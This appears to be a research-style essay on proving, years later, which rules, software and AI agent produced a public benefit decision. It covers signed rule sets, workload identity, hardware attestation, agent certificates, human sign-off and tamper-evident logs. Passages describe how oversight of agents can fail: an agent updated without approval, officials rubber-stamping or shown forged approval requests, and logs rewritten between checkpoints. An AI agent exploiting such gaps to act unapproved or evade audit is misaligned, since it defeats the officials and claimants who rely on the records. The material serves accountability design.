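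TUF is designed to find the current version, but the reviewer in 2031 wants the one from March 2026. She could run the same checks with the clock set to 14 March 2026 if the publisher kept the old files. TUF keeps every root file under its own number so that a computer that has been switched off for years can catch up with key changes, and it can optionally store the other lists and the files under their version numbers or digests. But the timestamp file always has the same name, so each new one replaces the last, and the evidence of which version was the latest on 14 March is lost unless someone saves it. The benefit software could do this by storing the timestamp file that it last accepted next to each package.

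Farley's draft also requires a verifier that checks the policy digest to compare it with the policy now in force, which would raise a warning for almost every package from 2026. The draft exempts archives from its 24-hour age limit but not from this comparison.

### Published rules in hospitals and at borders

Hospitals often run coded rules that other organisations wrote, for example to detect sepsis. *Artifact Signing*, a page in a trial-use guide from the health data standards body HL7 International, describes how a research institute can sign such rules so that changes by a hospital's IT team are detectable. A separate record holds the signature and its signer, time and purpose, so others can add their own signatures without changing the rules.

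HL7 International offers several options for what to sign. For clinical rules, it recommends leaving out the human-readable text and the housekeeping data, which changes when the rules move between servers. Moving the rules then doesn't invalidate the signature, but someone could also rewrite the explanation a doctor reads without invalidating it. A benefit authority that publishes code with plain-language guidance would do better to sign both, which another option allows. The recommended signature does cover the rules' status, so a publisher that changes it from "active" to "retired" has to sign again.

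One signature can cover several items, such as a set of rules and the lists of medical codes it uses. The signer puts the items in a JSON array, which keeps clear where each one begins and ends, unlike joining the files. For signatures that have to last, HL7 International recommends adding a timestamp and evidence that the certificate was still valid. It also suggests that signing lets a hospital show that it uses the authentic version, which seems to me to overstate what a signature can prove.

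The signature shows only that the hospital has an authentic copy of the rules. Showing that the hospital applied them to a particular patient would require a record of that decision that includes a digest of the rules.

According to ЕСОЗ, the public documentation of Ukraine's electronic health system, only an authorised health service employee can add a rule to the rule engine, and the employee must sign the rule digitally.

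The largest example comes from the EU Digital COVID Certificate. The certificate held facts about a vaccination, test or recovery, and each country decided which facts were enough for entry. According to WHO, countries exchanged these rules through a central gateway, along with signing keys, revocation lists and "value sets" such as lists of vaccine codes. The gateway specification from the eHealth Network (2022), a network of national health authorities, assigns keys and certificates to protect both the uploaded information and the connection.

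The rules were short programs in CertLogic, a small language based on JSON. *Example of a rule* works through one of them:

vaccination date + 14 days ≤ now ≤ vaccination date + 365 days

For a certificate recording a dose on 18 February 2021, the rule returns "true" when checked on 1 July 2021 and "false" when checked on 1 March 2022. Neither the rule nor the certificate contains the current time, which the app supplies separately, together with the value sets.

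Each rule also had a start and an end date. The project kept a public collection for developing and testing rules, eu-digital-green-certificates' *Digital COVID Certificates*. A program checked whether each contributed rule had the right structure, read only the fields it declared, and gave the expected answers in its test cases on a date when the rule was valid. This collection was unofficial, and the actual rules were at the gateway.

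*EU Digital COVID Certificates Gateway* (Hummel and Bointon, 2022) reports a security review of the gateway for the European Commission. The gateway's revocation-list interface accepted a file with the country field repeated three times and made it available to the other countries, whose software might have read it differently. The rules interface did not have this fault, and its documentation listed the checks it made.

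So the rules had dates, tests and a controlled route to the border, but the determinations left no record. Verifier apps had to work offline and could not store or forward any details of the certificates they scanned, according to the eHealth Network's *Guidelines on Technical Specifications for EU Digital COVID Certificates Volume 4* (2022). This protected privacy, but a traveller turned away by an official could at best find the rule for that day. She could not prove which version was on the official's phone or what answer it gave.

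The EU project handed over to the WHO on 1 July 2023, according to ehn-dcc-development's *Digital COVID Certificates*, an archived analysis of the rules countries had uploaded. WHO's *Publish Cert Logic business rules* (2026) still requires such rules to be published in its own trust network, but marks this requirement as experimental.

### Signed copies of the law itself

Some governments also authenticate the legal text from which programmers write the rules. Council Regulation 216/2013 made the electronic edition of the EU's Official Journal the authentic one from 1 July 2013. It requires the EU to sign that edition electronically, publish the certificate so that readers can check the signature, and keep access free for an unlimited period. The printed edition is authentic only if an exceptional disruption prevents electronic publication.

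The US Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for the states, approved the Uniform Electronic Legal Material Act in 2011. If a state enacts it and makes an electronic version of its law official, the publisher must give readers a way to check that their copy is unaltered. The publisher must also preserve the material and keep it permanently available. Courts presume that an authenticated copy is accurate, and anyone who disputes this must prove otherwise. Each state can choose its own technology, such as signatures or digests.

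Neither law covers executable code, but both are still useful for it. The housing authority could put the digest of the authenticated statute in its release.json file to identify the text its programmers worked from. It may need several digests, because the Official Journal publishes amendments as separate acts, and the consolidated versions that merge them have no legal force.

### A change that takes effect before its publication

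On 20 March 2026, six days after the housing decision, the authority publishes version 2026.4, with effect from 1 March. It raises the threshold from 1,000 to 1,200:

630 − 0.2 × (1,420 − 1,200) = 586

The package from 14 March is still genuine, and rerunning 2026.3 still gives 546. But the authority now owes the claimant 586 for March, 40 more than that. Nobody made a mistake on 14 March, because 2026.4 did not exist yet. The package proves that the authority applied 2026.3, but not that 2026.3 was the right law for March. It stopped being the right law for that month on 20 March.

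If 2026.3 already applied in February, the same claimant could have three different results:

| Date of decision | Month of the claim | Latest version on that date | Version that applies | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March | March | 2026.3 | 2026.4, once published | 546 at first, then 586 |
| 25 March | February | 2026.4 | 2026.3 | 546 |
| 25 March | March | 2026.4 | 2026.4 | 586 |

Software that always uses the newest version would wrongly pay 586 for February. The software needs to keep the older versions and choose one by the month of the claim. After 20 March, the authority should also issue a second package for March, with 586 and version 2026.4, and keep the first one. If it replaced the first package, a reviewer could no longer see that the authority had paid 546 or why.

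The reviewer therefore needs to know when each version took effect and when it was published. The signed rule files should include the effective date, but the publication date is harder to prove. A trusted timestamp from 20 March shows that version 2026.4 existed by then, but the authority might have finished it on 10 March and held it back. Copies that outsiders downloaded, or a log that they keep, are better evidence of when the public could first see it.

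*Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (Bae, 2026) gives some idea of how much such transitional rules can matter. Bae coded the Korean rules on which companies count as small or medium enterprises, ran the code on 1,677 listed companies for 2015 to 2023, and compared the results with the status that the companies gave in their annual reports. Korea replaced its size tests in 2015. A provision at the end of the amending decree let companies that qualified under the old tests keep their status until 31 March 2018, but the main text of the law does not mention this.

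Without the provision, Bae's code agreed with the companies' reports in 83–86% of cases from 2015 to 2017. With it, agreement rose to 89–90%. By this measure, an authority that had signed and published code for the main text alone would have got about one company in seven wrong in those three years, instead of about one in ten if it had included the provision. The amounts in the law mattered much less. When Bae applied the 2025 revenue ceilings to all earlier years, only 3.5% of the size decisions changed, and agreement barely changed.

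The companies' reports are not official rulings, so a result that agrees with them could still be wrong. Bae also sampled 60 of the remaining disagreements. About 32% pointed to ownership tests that his code left out, and 27% to a grace period that the company had probably used up before his data began. Most of the gap seems to come from missing facts rather than from misreading the law.

Legal theorists distinguish between a rule that is in force and a rule that applies to a given case. A repealed rule can still apply to older facts, as 2026.3 does to February. A rule can also be published before it applies. US tax amounts for a given year come out the previous autumn, so a program that takes the latest document before the date of its decision can end up with next year's figures. In Bae's comparison of 2,000 synthetic tax returns, using the previous year's law changed the tax by 1% or more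 on half of them.

### What a rerun needs besides the rules

Besides the right rule files, the reviewer needs the facts, the program that ran the rules and any reference data. If a country removes a vaccine from its list, the COVID rule that checks the list gives a different answer even though the rule itself has not changed. The same is true of a rule for a benefit that depends on a table of local rents. The authority can put such tables among the rule files, so that the digest covers them, or record a separate digest for each. To rerun a rule that uses the current time, the reviewer also needs the exact time from the original run.

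The version of the rule engine can also change the result. Suppose the claimant's income was 1,420.03, which makes the reduction 84.006. A release that rounds the reduction to the nearest penny pays 545.99, while one that rounds it down pays 546.00. The reviewer would see a mismatch of a penny and might suspect tampering. Old engines can also be hard to run. The developers of the COVID test collection ran their tools on version 16.10 of Node.js and noted that version 14.17 was already too old. A reviewer in 2031 may instead need a release that nobody maintains any more, so the authority should archive the engine along with the rules.

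None of the agent formats from Farley, Toraman and Abak requires all of this. Farley's policy digest includes the engine's name but not its version. His format also bans raw inputs from the receipt for privacy, so the authority would have to store the rent and income elsewhere and put only a digest in the receipt.

### Code as one reading of the law

Critics of coded rules object that a program is only one reading of a legal text. A statute can be vague or ambiguous, but the programmer has to choose one meaning, and a signature then makes that choice look official. Bae cites good evidence that a legal text can be read in more than one way. In one experiment, legally trained people coded the Australian Copyright Act and got different results unless they had first agreed on the key terms. In a study of the Italian electoral law, the same 2022 votes elected different deputies depending on how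 the law was read.

Bae encountered this problem in his own code. The Korean decree states that companies with protected status "shall not be deemed SMEs" under the law's ordinary three-year grace period. This could mean that they get no grace period while the protection lasts or that they never get one. Bae found no official interpretation or court decision that settled this, so he chose the stricter reading. The companies' reports matched it in 130 of the 189 cases where the two readings gave different results. This suggests that companies mostly followed the stricter reading, but a court could still decide the other way.

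Testing may not reveal a misreading of the law. In the COVID collection, the people who contributed a rule also supplied the expected answers, so a test could show that the rule did what they meant but not that they had understood the law. Bae makes the same criticism of research in which graders compare legal code written by language models with their own interpretation of the law. When four models wrote the Korean rules, supplying the relevant provisions helped less when he measured the results against the companies' reports than against his own code. He notes that this is partly due to how he set up the comparison.

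Supporters of official coded rules reply that someone has to interpret the law anyway. A benefit office that uses software already has a coded reading, usually written by its supplier and unseen by anyone outside. This argument builds on Mohun and Roberts's point that every agency makes its own translation. If the authority publishes its reading, a claimant's lawyer can find the line she disputes and challenge it. If the challenge succeeds, every other decision that used the same line can be identified.

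This reply seems right, but only if the legal text keeps priority over the code. If tribunals began to treat the signed program as the law, publication would make a mistaken reading harder to correct. An authority could reduce this danger by listing in each publication the provisions it found ambiguous and the reading it chose for each. The list would be part of the rule set, so the digest would cover it.

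Some provisions are not suitable for code. German hospitals must carry out a minimum number of certain operations each year to stay entitled to perform them, and insurers can refuse a hospital if they have "justified substantial doubts" about its forecast. Bae found that, among hospital sites below the minimum, the share still entitled to perform the operations rose from 34% to 64% over the years he studied, as the use of this standard changed. A program cannot work out whether a doubt is justified, but it can take an official's judgement as an input fact, and the package should then name that official and record the reasons.

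## Identifying the service and the certified agent that decided

The only signature on the housing package comes from a key called housing-agent-2026. A reader in 2031 could take it to mean that the housing authority made the decision, that its benefit software was running, that a particular agent approved the result, or that an official stands behind it. By itself the signature proves only that someone used the key. Each of these identities needs its own evidence:

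| Identity | In the example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | The housing authority | A certificate from an outside body that ties a key to the authority |
| Running service | housing-benefit 7.1 | A short-lived certificate that the program obtains when it starts |
| Agent | benefit-decider 4.2 | The agent certificate, plus the signature under housing-agent-2026 |
| Responsible person | The head of the benefits department | That person's own signature, if there is one |

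The package names the service, but only in a text field that the agent signed along with everything else. It does not name an official.

*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026), a specification for controlling what AI agents do, ties each action to a similar set: the human user, the service account, the agent and its session, and the privileges they held at the time. The list omits the organisation. A company checking its own agents already knows which organisation is involved, but a tribunal hearing a claimant's case cannot assume it.

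### How a program proves which program it is

A program could identify itself with a stored password, but anyone who copied the password could then impersonate it. SPIFFE, a standard for identifying running programs, avoids stored secrets, and SPIRE is the software that implements it. *Federating Trust Perimeters* (2026) explains that SPIRE checks the machine first and then the program. For the benefit software, the process would go like this:

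1. An administrator registers an identity for the benefit software, with the conditions a program must meet to get it.
2. A small SPIRE program on each machine proves to the central SPIRE server which machine it is running on.
3. The benefit software starts and asks the SPIRE program on its machine for a certificate, without presenting any password.
4. The SPIRE program asks the operating system or container platform what is making the request.
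5. If the answers meet the conditions, the benefit software gets a short-lived certificate, which SPIRE renews automatically.

According to *AI Identity* (2026), the conditions for obtaining an identity can include the user account and the digest of the container image (the packaged copy of the program). If the administrator registers only the account, any program running under it can obtain the identity, including an altered one. Registering the digest restricts the identity to one image, so release 7.2 cannot obtain the identity of release 7.1.

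The technology for identifying services is well established. *AIP* (2026) lists Uber, Stripe and Netflix as users of SPIFFE, and *AI Identity* reports that the payments company Block runs it in production with related standards for agents. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, apply existing standards to AI agents instead of defining new protocols. An IETF working group has adopted their draft, according to its status page (IETF, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*), so it is further along in the standards process than the individual drafts by Farley and Toraman. However, *AIP* points out that the authorisation section of an earlier version contained only "TODO Security". What a program may do still has to be decided separately, because SPIFFE only identifies which program is calling.

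The service's certificate has usually expired long before anyone appeals. To leave lasting evidence, the service would have to sign the package itself while its certificate was valid, and the authority would have to keep the certificate. The trusted timestamp would then show that the service signed before the certificate expired.

A bigger problem for the claimant is that the authority runs the SPIRE server, so its administrators could register the benefit software's identity for a different program. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) notes that SPIFFE relies on knowledge and control of the infrastructure, which agents from different organisations do not share. So the certificate helps the authority catch an impostor on its own network but gives the claimant little protection against the authority.

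### Tying a key to measured code

Hardware attestation reduces how much she has to trust the administrators. Some processors can run a program in an enclave, a protected area of memory that the rest of the machine cannot read. The processor hashes the code while loading it, producing a digest called the measurement. The program then creates a key pair inside the enclave and requests a signed report containing the measurement and a digest of the new public key. The processor signs the report with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer.

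A reviewer checks the manufacturer's signature and compares the measurement with the published one for housing-benefit 7.1. If the measurements match, that release created the key. A later signature under the key came from the same code, provided that the code never exports the private key.

*Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (2026) proposes an architecture in which each AI agent gets a SPIFFE certificate and a short-lived token for one class of action. The token is tied to the enclave's measurement, so another process on a compromised machine cannot reuse it.

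The reviewer still has to trust several things:

- The manufacturer designed the chip properly and protected its keys.
- The published measurement really belongs to release 7.1. She can check this herself only if the source code is available and compiling it again gives identical files.
- The code is correct. An enclave will run a faulty calculation as faithfully as a good one.
- The inputs are genuine. An administrator who cannot touch the program may still be able to change 1,240 to 1,420 in the database that it reads.

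The measurement may also leave out rule files or instructions that the program loads later. It leaves out any language model that runs on another company's servers, and many agents rely mainly on such a model.

### What counts as the same agent

A version number and a digest of the files are enough to identify an ordinary program. An agent that uses a language model also depends on the model, its written instructions, the tools it can call and the documents it can search. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) includes all of these in an agent's registration, along with its owner, its issuer and the points at which a human must approve. It treats a change of model or instructions as a reason to revoke the agent's credentials. New or changed tools need fresh approval, because a tool supplier can expand what an agent can do without anyone installing a new release.

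Replacing the model an agent uses could change how often it turns people away, even if the controls around it stay the same. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Kereopa-Yorke and others of ten models from five vendors, in which the highest and lowest refusal rates differed by 95.9 percentage points. The gap fell to 21.9 points when the researchers put the same layer of fixed checks around every model. Language models wrote and audited the test questions, so the exact figures may not carry over to benefit claims.

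The authority could therefore list every part of benefit-decider with its digest and hash the list, as it does for its rule files. It cannot hash a model that it only reaches over the internet, so it has to rely on the provider's version name. Blycha and colleagues propose that an agent's credential record this difference by showing whether its model is fixed, versioned or attested by its provider. The other party can then insist on a stronger level for more serious business.

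A cryptographic identifier may not track any of these parts. *Context Lineage Assurance for Non-Human Identities in Critical Multi-Agent Systems* (Malkapuram, Gangavarapu and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent's identifier as a digest of its public key, its provider's domain and a time. An operator could replace the model and keep the identifier, the key and the list of skills unchanged. The agent itself signs the identifier and the list of skills, so the signature does not show that anyone else has approved those skills. Each action record also includes a separate digest for details such as the policy and version, which could show an update.

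### The agent certificate, field by field

An agent certificate adds the outside approval. Suppose that a benefits inspectorate tested benefit-decider 4.1 in late 2025 and issued this one:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Approving body | The benefits inspectorate, with its key identifier |
| Agent's key | The public key of housing-agent-2026 |
| Agent version | benefit-decider 4.1, with the digest of its list of parts |
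| Class of determinations | Housing benefit awards of up to 700 a month, no refusals |
| Evidence | Digest of the test report |
| Validity | 1 January to 31 December 2026 |
| Status | Where to find the inspectorate's signed status list |
| Signature | The inspectorate's, over all the fields above |

The approving body matters most, because a certificate that the housing authority issued to its own agent would record little more than an internal sign-off. A general certificate for the organisation would not help much either. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, attests to an audited process for handling AI risks, but not that any particular system is safe, lawful or fair.

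The version field is easy to leave out. In *AESP* (2026), a payment protocol for agents, a person signs a certificate that lists the agent's key, its capabilities, a digest of its policy, the most it may spend on its own and an expiry date. The certificate has no field for the model or software version, so it would stay valid after any update that kept the key and the policy.

The class of determinations limits what a signature under the agent's key can authorise. It includes the award of 546 but not refusals, so the agent's signature could not authorise a refusal even if the refusal was right.

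The inspectorate keeps its report in its own files, but the digest identifies which report it relied on. Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, proposes a similar scheme for high-risk AI in general, with a certificate that states the permitted scope, the policy version, any conditions, the digest of an audit package, the expiry date and the revocation status. The approver scores each system on risk, alignment, effects on third parties, human control and auditability, and approves it only if every score reaches a threshold. Saparning defines the risk score as the probability and severity of harm, so the scale would have to be reversed, with higher scores meaning less risk, for the rule to make sense. The scheme is a design, but its main idea seems right: approval has to be a continuing state rather than a single event, because models change.

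*Who Can Say No?* (2026) points out that an agent keeps running after the person who set it up has moved on. The paper proposes a register in which every agent has a named owner, a one-line purpose in the owner's words and a date on which it stops unless someone renews it. The expiry date means that someone has to look at the agent again to keep it running.

The status field covers what happens before that date. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes four agent states (registered, active, suspended and retired) and the retention of retired agents' records. The reviewer needs to know the agent's status on 14 March 2026, so the inspectorate also has to keep its old status lists.

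### An update on 10 March

On 10 March 2026 the authority replaces benefit-decider 4.1 with version 4.2, which uses a newer language model to read payslips. The authority keeps the same signing key and does not tell the inspectorate. Four days later the new version awards the claimant 546.

The reviewer's earlier checks would all pass, including the check on the certificate's dates. She would find the problem only if she also compared the agent version in the package with the version in the certificate. The package lists 4.2 and the certificate lists 4.1, so nobody outside the authority had approved version 4.2 when it made the decision.

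The amount can still be correct despite the mismatch. The calculation is easy to repeat, and if the income figure came from the tax office, version 4.2 may not have affected it. But if the new model read 1,420 off a payslip, it performed the step that the claimant disputes without approval.

A careless authority might also forget to change the label, so that packages from version 4.2 were still labelled 4.1. The digest of the parts list would expose this if the service computed it from the files it actually loaded. *Who Can Say No?* gives a relevant rule: the system watching an agent should write the record of what the agent did, and the agent itself never should. A dishonest administrator could still make the service insert the old digest. The authority could prevent this by keeping the signing key in a separate component that signs only for a program whose attested measurement matches the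 certificate. The first claim on 10 March would then have failed, and someone would have had to call the inspectorate.

Suppose the inspectorate approves version 4.2 on 20 March. The new certificate should start on that date, because backdating it would hide the gap. The authority can search its packages for every determination version 4.2 made between 10 and 20 March and have an official review them. *Mandato* has a suitable procedure, ratification, in which the responsible party approves an earlier action by adding a new signed record. The old record stays unchanged, so a later reader sees both the gap and the approval. Whether late approval cures the defect is a separate legal question.

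### Four proposals from 2026

Several proposals from 2026 connect an agent to somebody who answers for it, and they start from different places.

*Provable Compliance* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a white paper by executives of the identity company ChainIT, starts with a registration record. The record lists the agent's organisation, a responsible party or role, the deployment, the software or workload identity, the permitted tools, the attestation method, the public key and a version history. It establishes what the agent is but does not permit it to act. A second record holds that permission, along with the person or organisation that granted it, its purpose, the limits on value and the conditions for revoking it. In the housing claim, the authority could therefore register version 4.2 on 10 March without authorising it to decide anything.

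In *Mandato*, the responsible party first signs a mandate that identifies the agent by its key pair, a fingerprint of the deployment, and the model and version. The mandate also lists which tools the agent may use and with what values. Each entry makes an action automatic, subject to a person's confirmation, or forbidden. The housing authority could make awards up to 700 automatic and require confirmation for refusals. A proxy between the agent and its tools checks every call and blocks any without a matching mandate. On 10 March, version 4.2 would no longer match. An agent may pass part of its mandate to another agent, but it can only narrow the permission and cannot remove a confirmation requirement.

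Blycha and colleagues propose an Autonomy Under Law Architecture in which registration would have legal effect. Each AI system gets an entry on an independent register, tied to an identified legal person and to a cryptographic commitment to the system's state. Software running beside the agent checks this commitment before assessing any action, and an unauthorised learning update is a ground for revocation. The registrar holds the legal person's name, but the public entry omits it, so a claimant would have to learn it from what the agent presents or through whatever disclosure the law allows. The legal person may also be a company or public body, so the register alone might lead her back to the housing authority without identifying an official.

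*Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (Dave, Grabaskas and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol for the thousands of questions and answers that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission exchanges with companies applying for reactor licences. Agents on both sides draft and sign the messages, and a shared record stores them all. Agents can finish routine work, such as checking cross-references, without anyone's approval. But when an agent wants to do something legally binding, such as issue a formal question that starts a deadline, the task stops in a state called "auth-required" and can continue only after a named official signs with his or her own key. If the official refuses, the task ends as failed, with the reasons attached.

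The four have reached different stages:

| Proposal | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Blackburn and colleagues | In production: identity records for people and organisations, the authority record, the rules engine | The signed compliance decision is in development, and the process for manual review is only a proposal |
| *Mandato* | A specification and a system under construction | Measurements, for which there is a plan |
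| Blycha and colleagues | A design, with simulations under way | Simulation results, a formal specification and a threat model |
| Dave and colleagues | A working pilot with several agents | Savings in real reviews; the published figures are projections |

Blackburn and colleagues' list of what is in production does not mention the agent registration record, so a buyer should ask whether that record is in production. No one has yet shown that any of these systems can identify the agent behind a contested public decision years later. Workload identity is the only part of the chain that has been in production for a long time.

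### Output that may not repeat

Coded rules give the same answer each time they are run on the same facts, but a language model may not. Errico attributes this to sampling (choosing each word partly at random), sampling settings and model updates. The signature on a language model's output proves that this version of the agent produced it on that occasion, but not that the agent would produce it again.

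Suppose benefit-decider 4.2 read the claimant's payslip and returned 1,420. In 2031 the reviewer runs the same model on the same payslip and gets 1,240. The model may have read the slip differently this time, so the mismatch does not show that anyone altered the package. If she gets 1,420 again, the model may have made the same mistake twice. She would learn more from a hundred runs. If 60 gave 1,420 and 40 gave 1,240, the authority should not have relied on a single reading. But she may not be able to run the model, because its provider could have withdrawn it years earlier.

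The practical solution is to treat the model's output as an input fact. The package should contain the figure, the model's version and settings, and digests of the payslip and the instructions. The reviewer can then rerun the rules from the recorded figure and check that figure against the payslip. Blycha and colleagues' architecture likewise records a language model's judgement wherever a clause needs one, so anyone can later replay the decision from the record. *Mandato* goes further and excludes model output from the authorisation decision.

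This works less well when the model supplies reasons instead of a number. If it concludes that a claimant and her lodger live as a couple, no payslip can confirm this, and a second run may produce an equally fluent argument for the opposite conclusion. Dave and colleagues warn that "a signed hallucination is a permanent hallucination". Their protocol requires an agent to cite sources for every binding statement, and leaves statements without sources for a human to write. A reviewer can at least check the cited source, although it may not support the conclusion.

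### Whether a person should sign as well

Dave and colleagues argue for human signatures on the ground that the law gives regulatory authority to accountable officials. An agent may propose a binding act, but only an official may commit to it. Requiring both the agent's key and an official's key also improves security, because a thief who steals only one cannot issue a valid determination. The official's signature can also cover the evidence. Malkapuram and colleagues work through an example from the US government's approval process for cloud services, in which each human approval is tied to the documents it concerns, so the official cannot later claim to have approved something else.

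The argument against having an official sign approvals is that people stop reading what they approve. Errico notes that agents can carry out hundreds of actions a minute, and that reviewers under this load approve everything or give up. Attackers can also forge an approval request, or show the official one action while the software performs another. The official's signature would be valid in each case.

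An official in a benefit office who signs 400 determinations in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, with no breaks. If a proper check takes ten minutes, the same official can do only 48. The office could also collect the 400 determinations in a Merkle tree and have the official sign the root once. Every claimant would then have a valid human signature on her case, but the accompanying proof would contain up to nine digests, from which a careful reviewer could tell that the official had signed a large batch at once.

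A signature added only as a formality may be worse than no signature, because it suggests that someone considered the case and lets the authority blame an individual for a fault in the software.

For routine awards, it seems more honest for an official to sign the agent's mandate, including its limits, and take responsibility for the whole class. Officials can then reserve individual signatures for refusals, unusually large amounts, and cases where a language model had to judge the facts. Blycha and colleagues take a similar view, in which responsible people write their judgement into the agent's instructions beforehand and see only the cases those instructions cannot resolve. This approach depends on defining the class well, because a person may never look at the case of a claimant inside it unless she appeals.

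Where a person does sign, the package should make it possible to tell whether they checked the proposal first. It could record what the official saw, when the case opened on the screen and when the official signed. *Mandato*'s evaluation plan includes the typical time people take to confirm an action and how often they abandon the task. An auditor could add the share of proposals that each official changes or rejects. An official who has approved 10,000 proposals in a row, at a few seconds each, has probably not been checking them. The office could test this by slipping in cases with known errors.

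## Formal analysis: what signatures, chains and witnesses can prove

The guarantees of a signature are exactly defined, as are those of the chains, trees and outside witnesses that an authority can add to it. A signature does not show how carefully an official or an agent looked at a case.

### The definition of a secure signature

Cryptographers define security through a game. Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, credit this strong notion of security to Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest. The game goes like this:

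1. A referee makes a key pair and gives the attacker the public key.
2. The attacker asks for signatures on as many messages as he likes, and can choose each message after seeing the earlier signatures.
3. The attacker hands in one message with a signature.

The scheme is secure if no attacker with a realistic amount of computing power has more than a negligible chance of producing a valid signature on a message he never asked to have signed.

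Step 2 gives the attacker much the same thing he could get from the housing authority's online calculator, where anyone can type in rents and incomes and get signed estimates back.

Suppose the reviewer in 2031 finds a valid signature under the key housing-agent-2026 on the claimant's package. Either someone with the private key signed those bytes, or someone without it produced a signature on bytes that the key had never signed. The second person would have won the game. So the reviewer can conclude that a holder of this key signed these bytes, provided that:

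- The mathematical problem behind the scheme is hard. For Ed25519, the best known way to work out the private key on an ordinary computer takes about 2^128 steps.
- Nobody can find two packages with the same digest. In the layout used for the housing package the key signs a digest, so one signature would fit both.
- The private key has stayed secret.
- The public key came from a trust anchor and belongs to the party named there.
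- The signing and checking programs follow the scheme correctly.

Only the first two are mathematical assumptions. The others depend on people and software, and a proof of security cannot help if they fail.

The game also assumes that whoever made the key pair was honest, so its guarantee protects the authority from forgers but not the reviewer from the authority. Ed25519 verification checks that S·B = R + k·A, where A is the public key and k depends on the message. The curve has a neutral point, which changes nothing when added to another point. If the authority registers the neutral point as its public key, k·A is also the neutral point, and the equation becomes S·B = R. The message then has no effect on the check, so one signature is valid for every possible package. Whoever compiles the reviewer's list of keys should therefore reject this point and the few others that cause similar problems.

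An authority with a valid key can also sign one package for 546 and another for 646. Neither is a forgery under the definition. To detect the second package, someone has to know what the authority already signed.

### Four records in a chain and in a tree

Suppose that the authority makes four determinations on the morning of 14 March, for 310, 546, 415 and 688. Call the digests of the four signed packages p1 to p4. In a hash chain, each link covers the one before it:

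```
c1 = SHA-256(p1)
c2 = SHA-256(c1 ‖ p2)
c3 = SHA-256(c2 ‖ p3)
c4 = SHA-256(c3 ‖ p4)
```

If the authority swaps the second package for another, p2 changes, and so do c2, c3 and c4. Anyone who wrote down c4 at noon can detect the swap. But to show the claimant that her package is in the chain, the authority has to give her c1, p3 and p4. If a million packages came after hers, she would need a million digests, or about 32 megabytes.

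A Merkle tree, built this time over whole packages instead of the fields of one, makes this proof much shorter:

```
a, b, c, d = SHA-256(0x00 ‖ package), for packages 1 to 4
g    = SHA-256(0x01 ‖ a ‖ b)
h    = SHA-256(0x01 ‖ c ‖ d)
root = SHA-256(0x01 ‖ g ‖ h)
```

The claimant's package is number 2. Her inclusion proof consists of the package's position and two digests, a and h. She hashes her package to get b, combines b with a to get g, combines g with h, and compares the result with the root. For a million packages, the proof has 20 digests, which take up 640 bytes.

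The root commits to all four packages. If two different lists of four packages gave the same root, then two different inputs somewhere in the tree would have the same digest, and nobody knows how to find such a pair.

A second kind of proof, called a consistency proof, shows that the log has only grown. After three packages, the root was SHA-256(0x01 ‖ g ‖ c). To show that the four-package tree contains the same first three packages, the authority supplies c, d and g. The checker rebuilds the old root from g and c, and the new root from g, c and d. If both match, the authority has changed nothing in the first three packages. For a million packages, the proof has at most 21 digests.

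### From linked timestamps to public logs

Haber and Stornetta linked timestamp records so that documents could be dated without trusting the timestamping service. Each certificate contains the digest and time of the client's document, details of the previous request, and a digest of the links before that. When the next request arrives, the service tells the client who made it. Anyone who later doubts the date can ask the neighbouring clients for their certificates and follow the chain in either direction.

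The time-stamping service can't insert a backdated document, because it has already issued the certificates that would have to refer to it. To cheat, it would have to invent a chain of false clients too long for any challenger to have the patience to follow. One remedy is to publish the latest link where nobody can withdraw it. The company Surety has used these ideas since 1995 and printed its current digest in the New York Times, according to Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020).

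The 1991 paper also describes a second scheme, which is closer to today's witnesses. The document's digest determines, through a random-looking calculation, which k clients must sign and date it. A cheat cannot choose the signers, so he has to keep altering the document until the calculation picks k clients who will all sign a false date. If a fraction ε of all clients would do so, this takes about (1/ε)^k attempts. Even if 90% would, requiring 500 signatures would force him to make about 10^23 attempts.

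Schneier and Kelsey's *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* describes how to protect existing log entries from an intruder who takes over the logging computer. The computer authenticates each entry with a secret key, then replaces the key with its hash and erases the old one. An intruder who takes over at noon finds only the noon key. He cannot reverse the hash function to recover earlier keys, so he cannot alter earlier entries without detection. He can still write false entries from noon on. He can also delete entries, but the gap will show when a trusted machine next checks the log.

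This design works less well against the operator itself, because whoever has the starting key can recompute all the later ones and rewrite the whole log. To prevent this, the housing authority would have to send that key to an outside party at the start and delete its own copy, but the outside party could then forge entries. Schneier and Kelsey also suggest that machines exchange their latest chain values and enter them in each other's logs, so that nobody can rewrite one log undetected without also rewriting the others.

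Certificate Transparency applied these methods to the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) specifies public logs built as Merkle trees, with inclusion and consistency proofs like the ones above. When a log operator accepts a certificate, it signs a promise to add it within a fixed time. If the certificate never appears, the signed promise is evidence against the operator. Website owners can watch the logs for certificates they never requested.

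### Rewriting and forked histories

A checkpoint is a signed statement of how many records a log holds and what its root is. Suppose the housing authority sends one to an outside party at noon each day. At 11:00 on 14 March, it could still replace the 546 package with one for 646, recompute b, g and the root, and send a checkpoint for the new tree. Nobody outside would notice unless the claimant or someone else already had the original package.

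*The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)* (Mih, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft, states this limit explicitly. To an outsider, any entry after the last witnessed checkpoint is only as strong as an entry in a log with no witness. The window for backdating is the interval between checkpoints plus the witness's delay, or 25 hours with daily checkpoints and a one-hour delay. The design could suit a benefit authority, because the packages stay on the authority's own computers and a checkpoint reveals only how many there are and how often the authority reports. Mih requires the authority to declare its interval in advance, so that a missing checkpoint serves as a warning.

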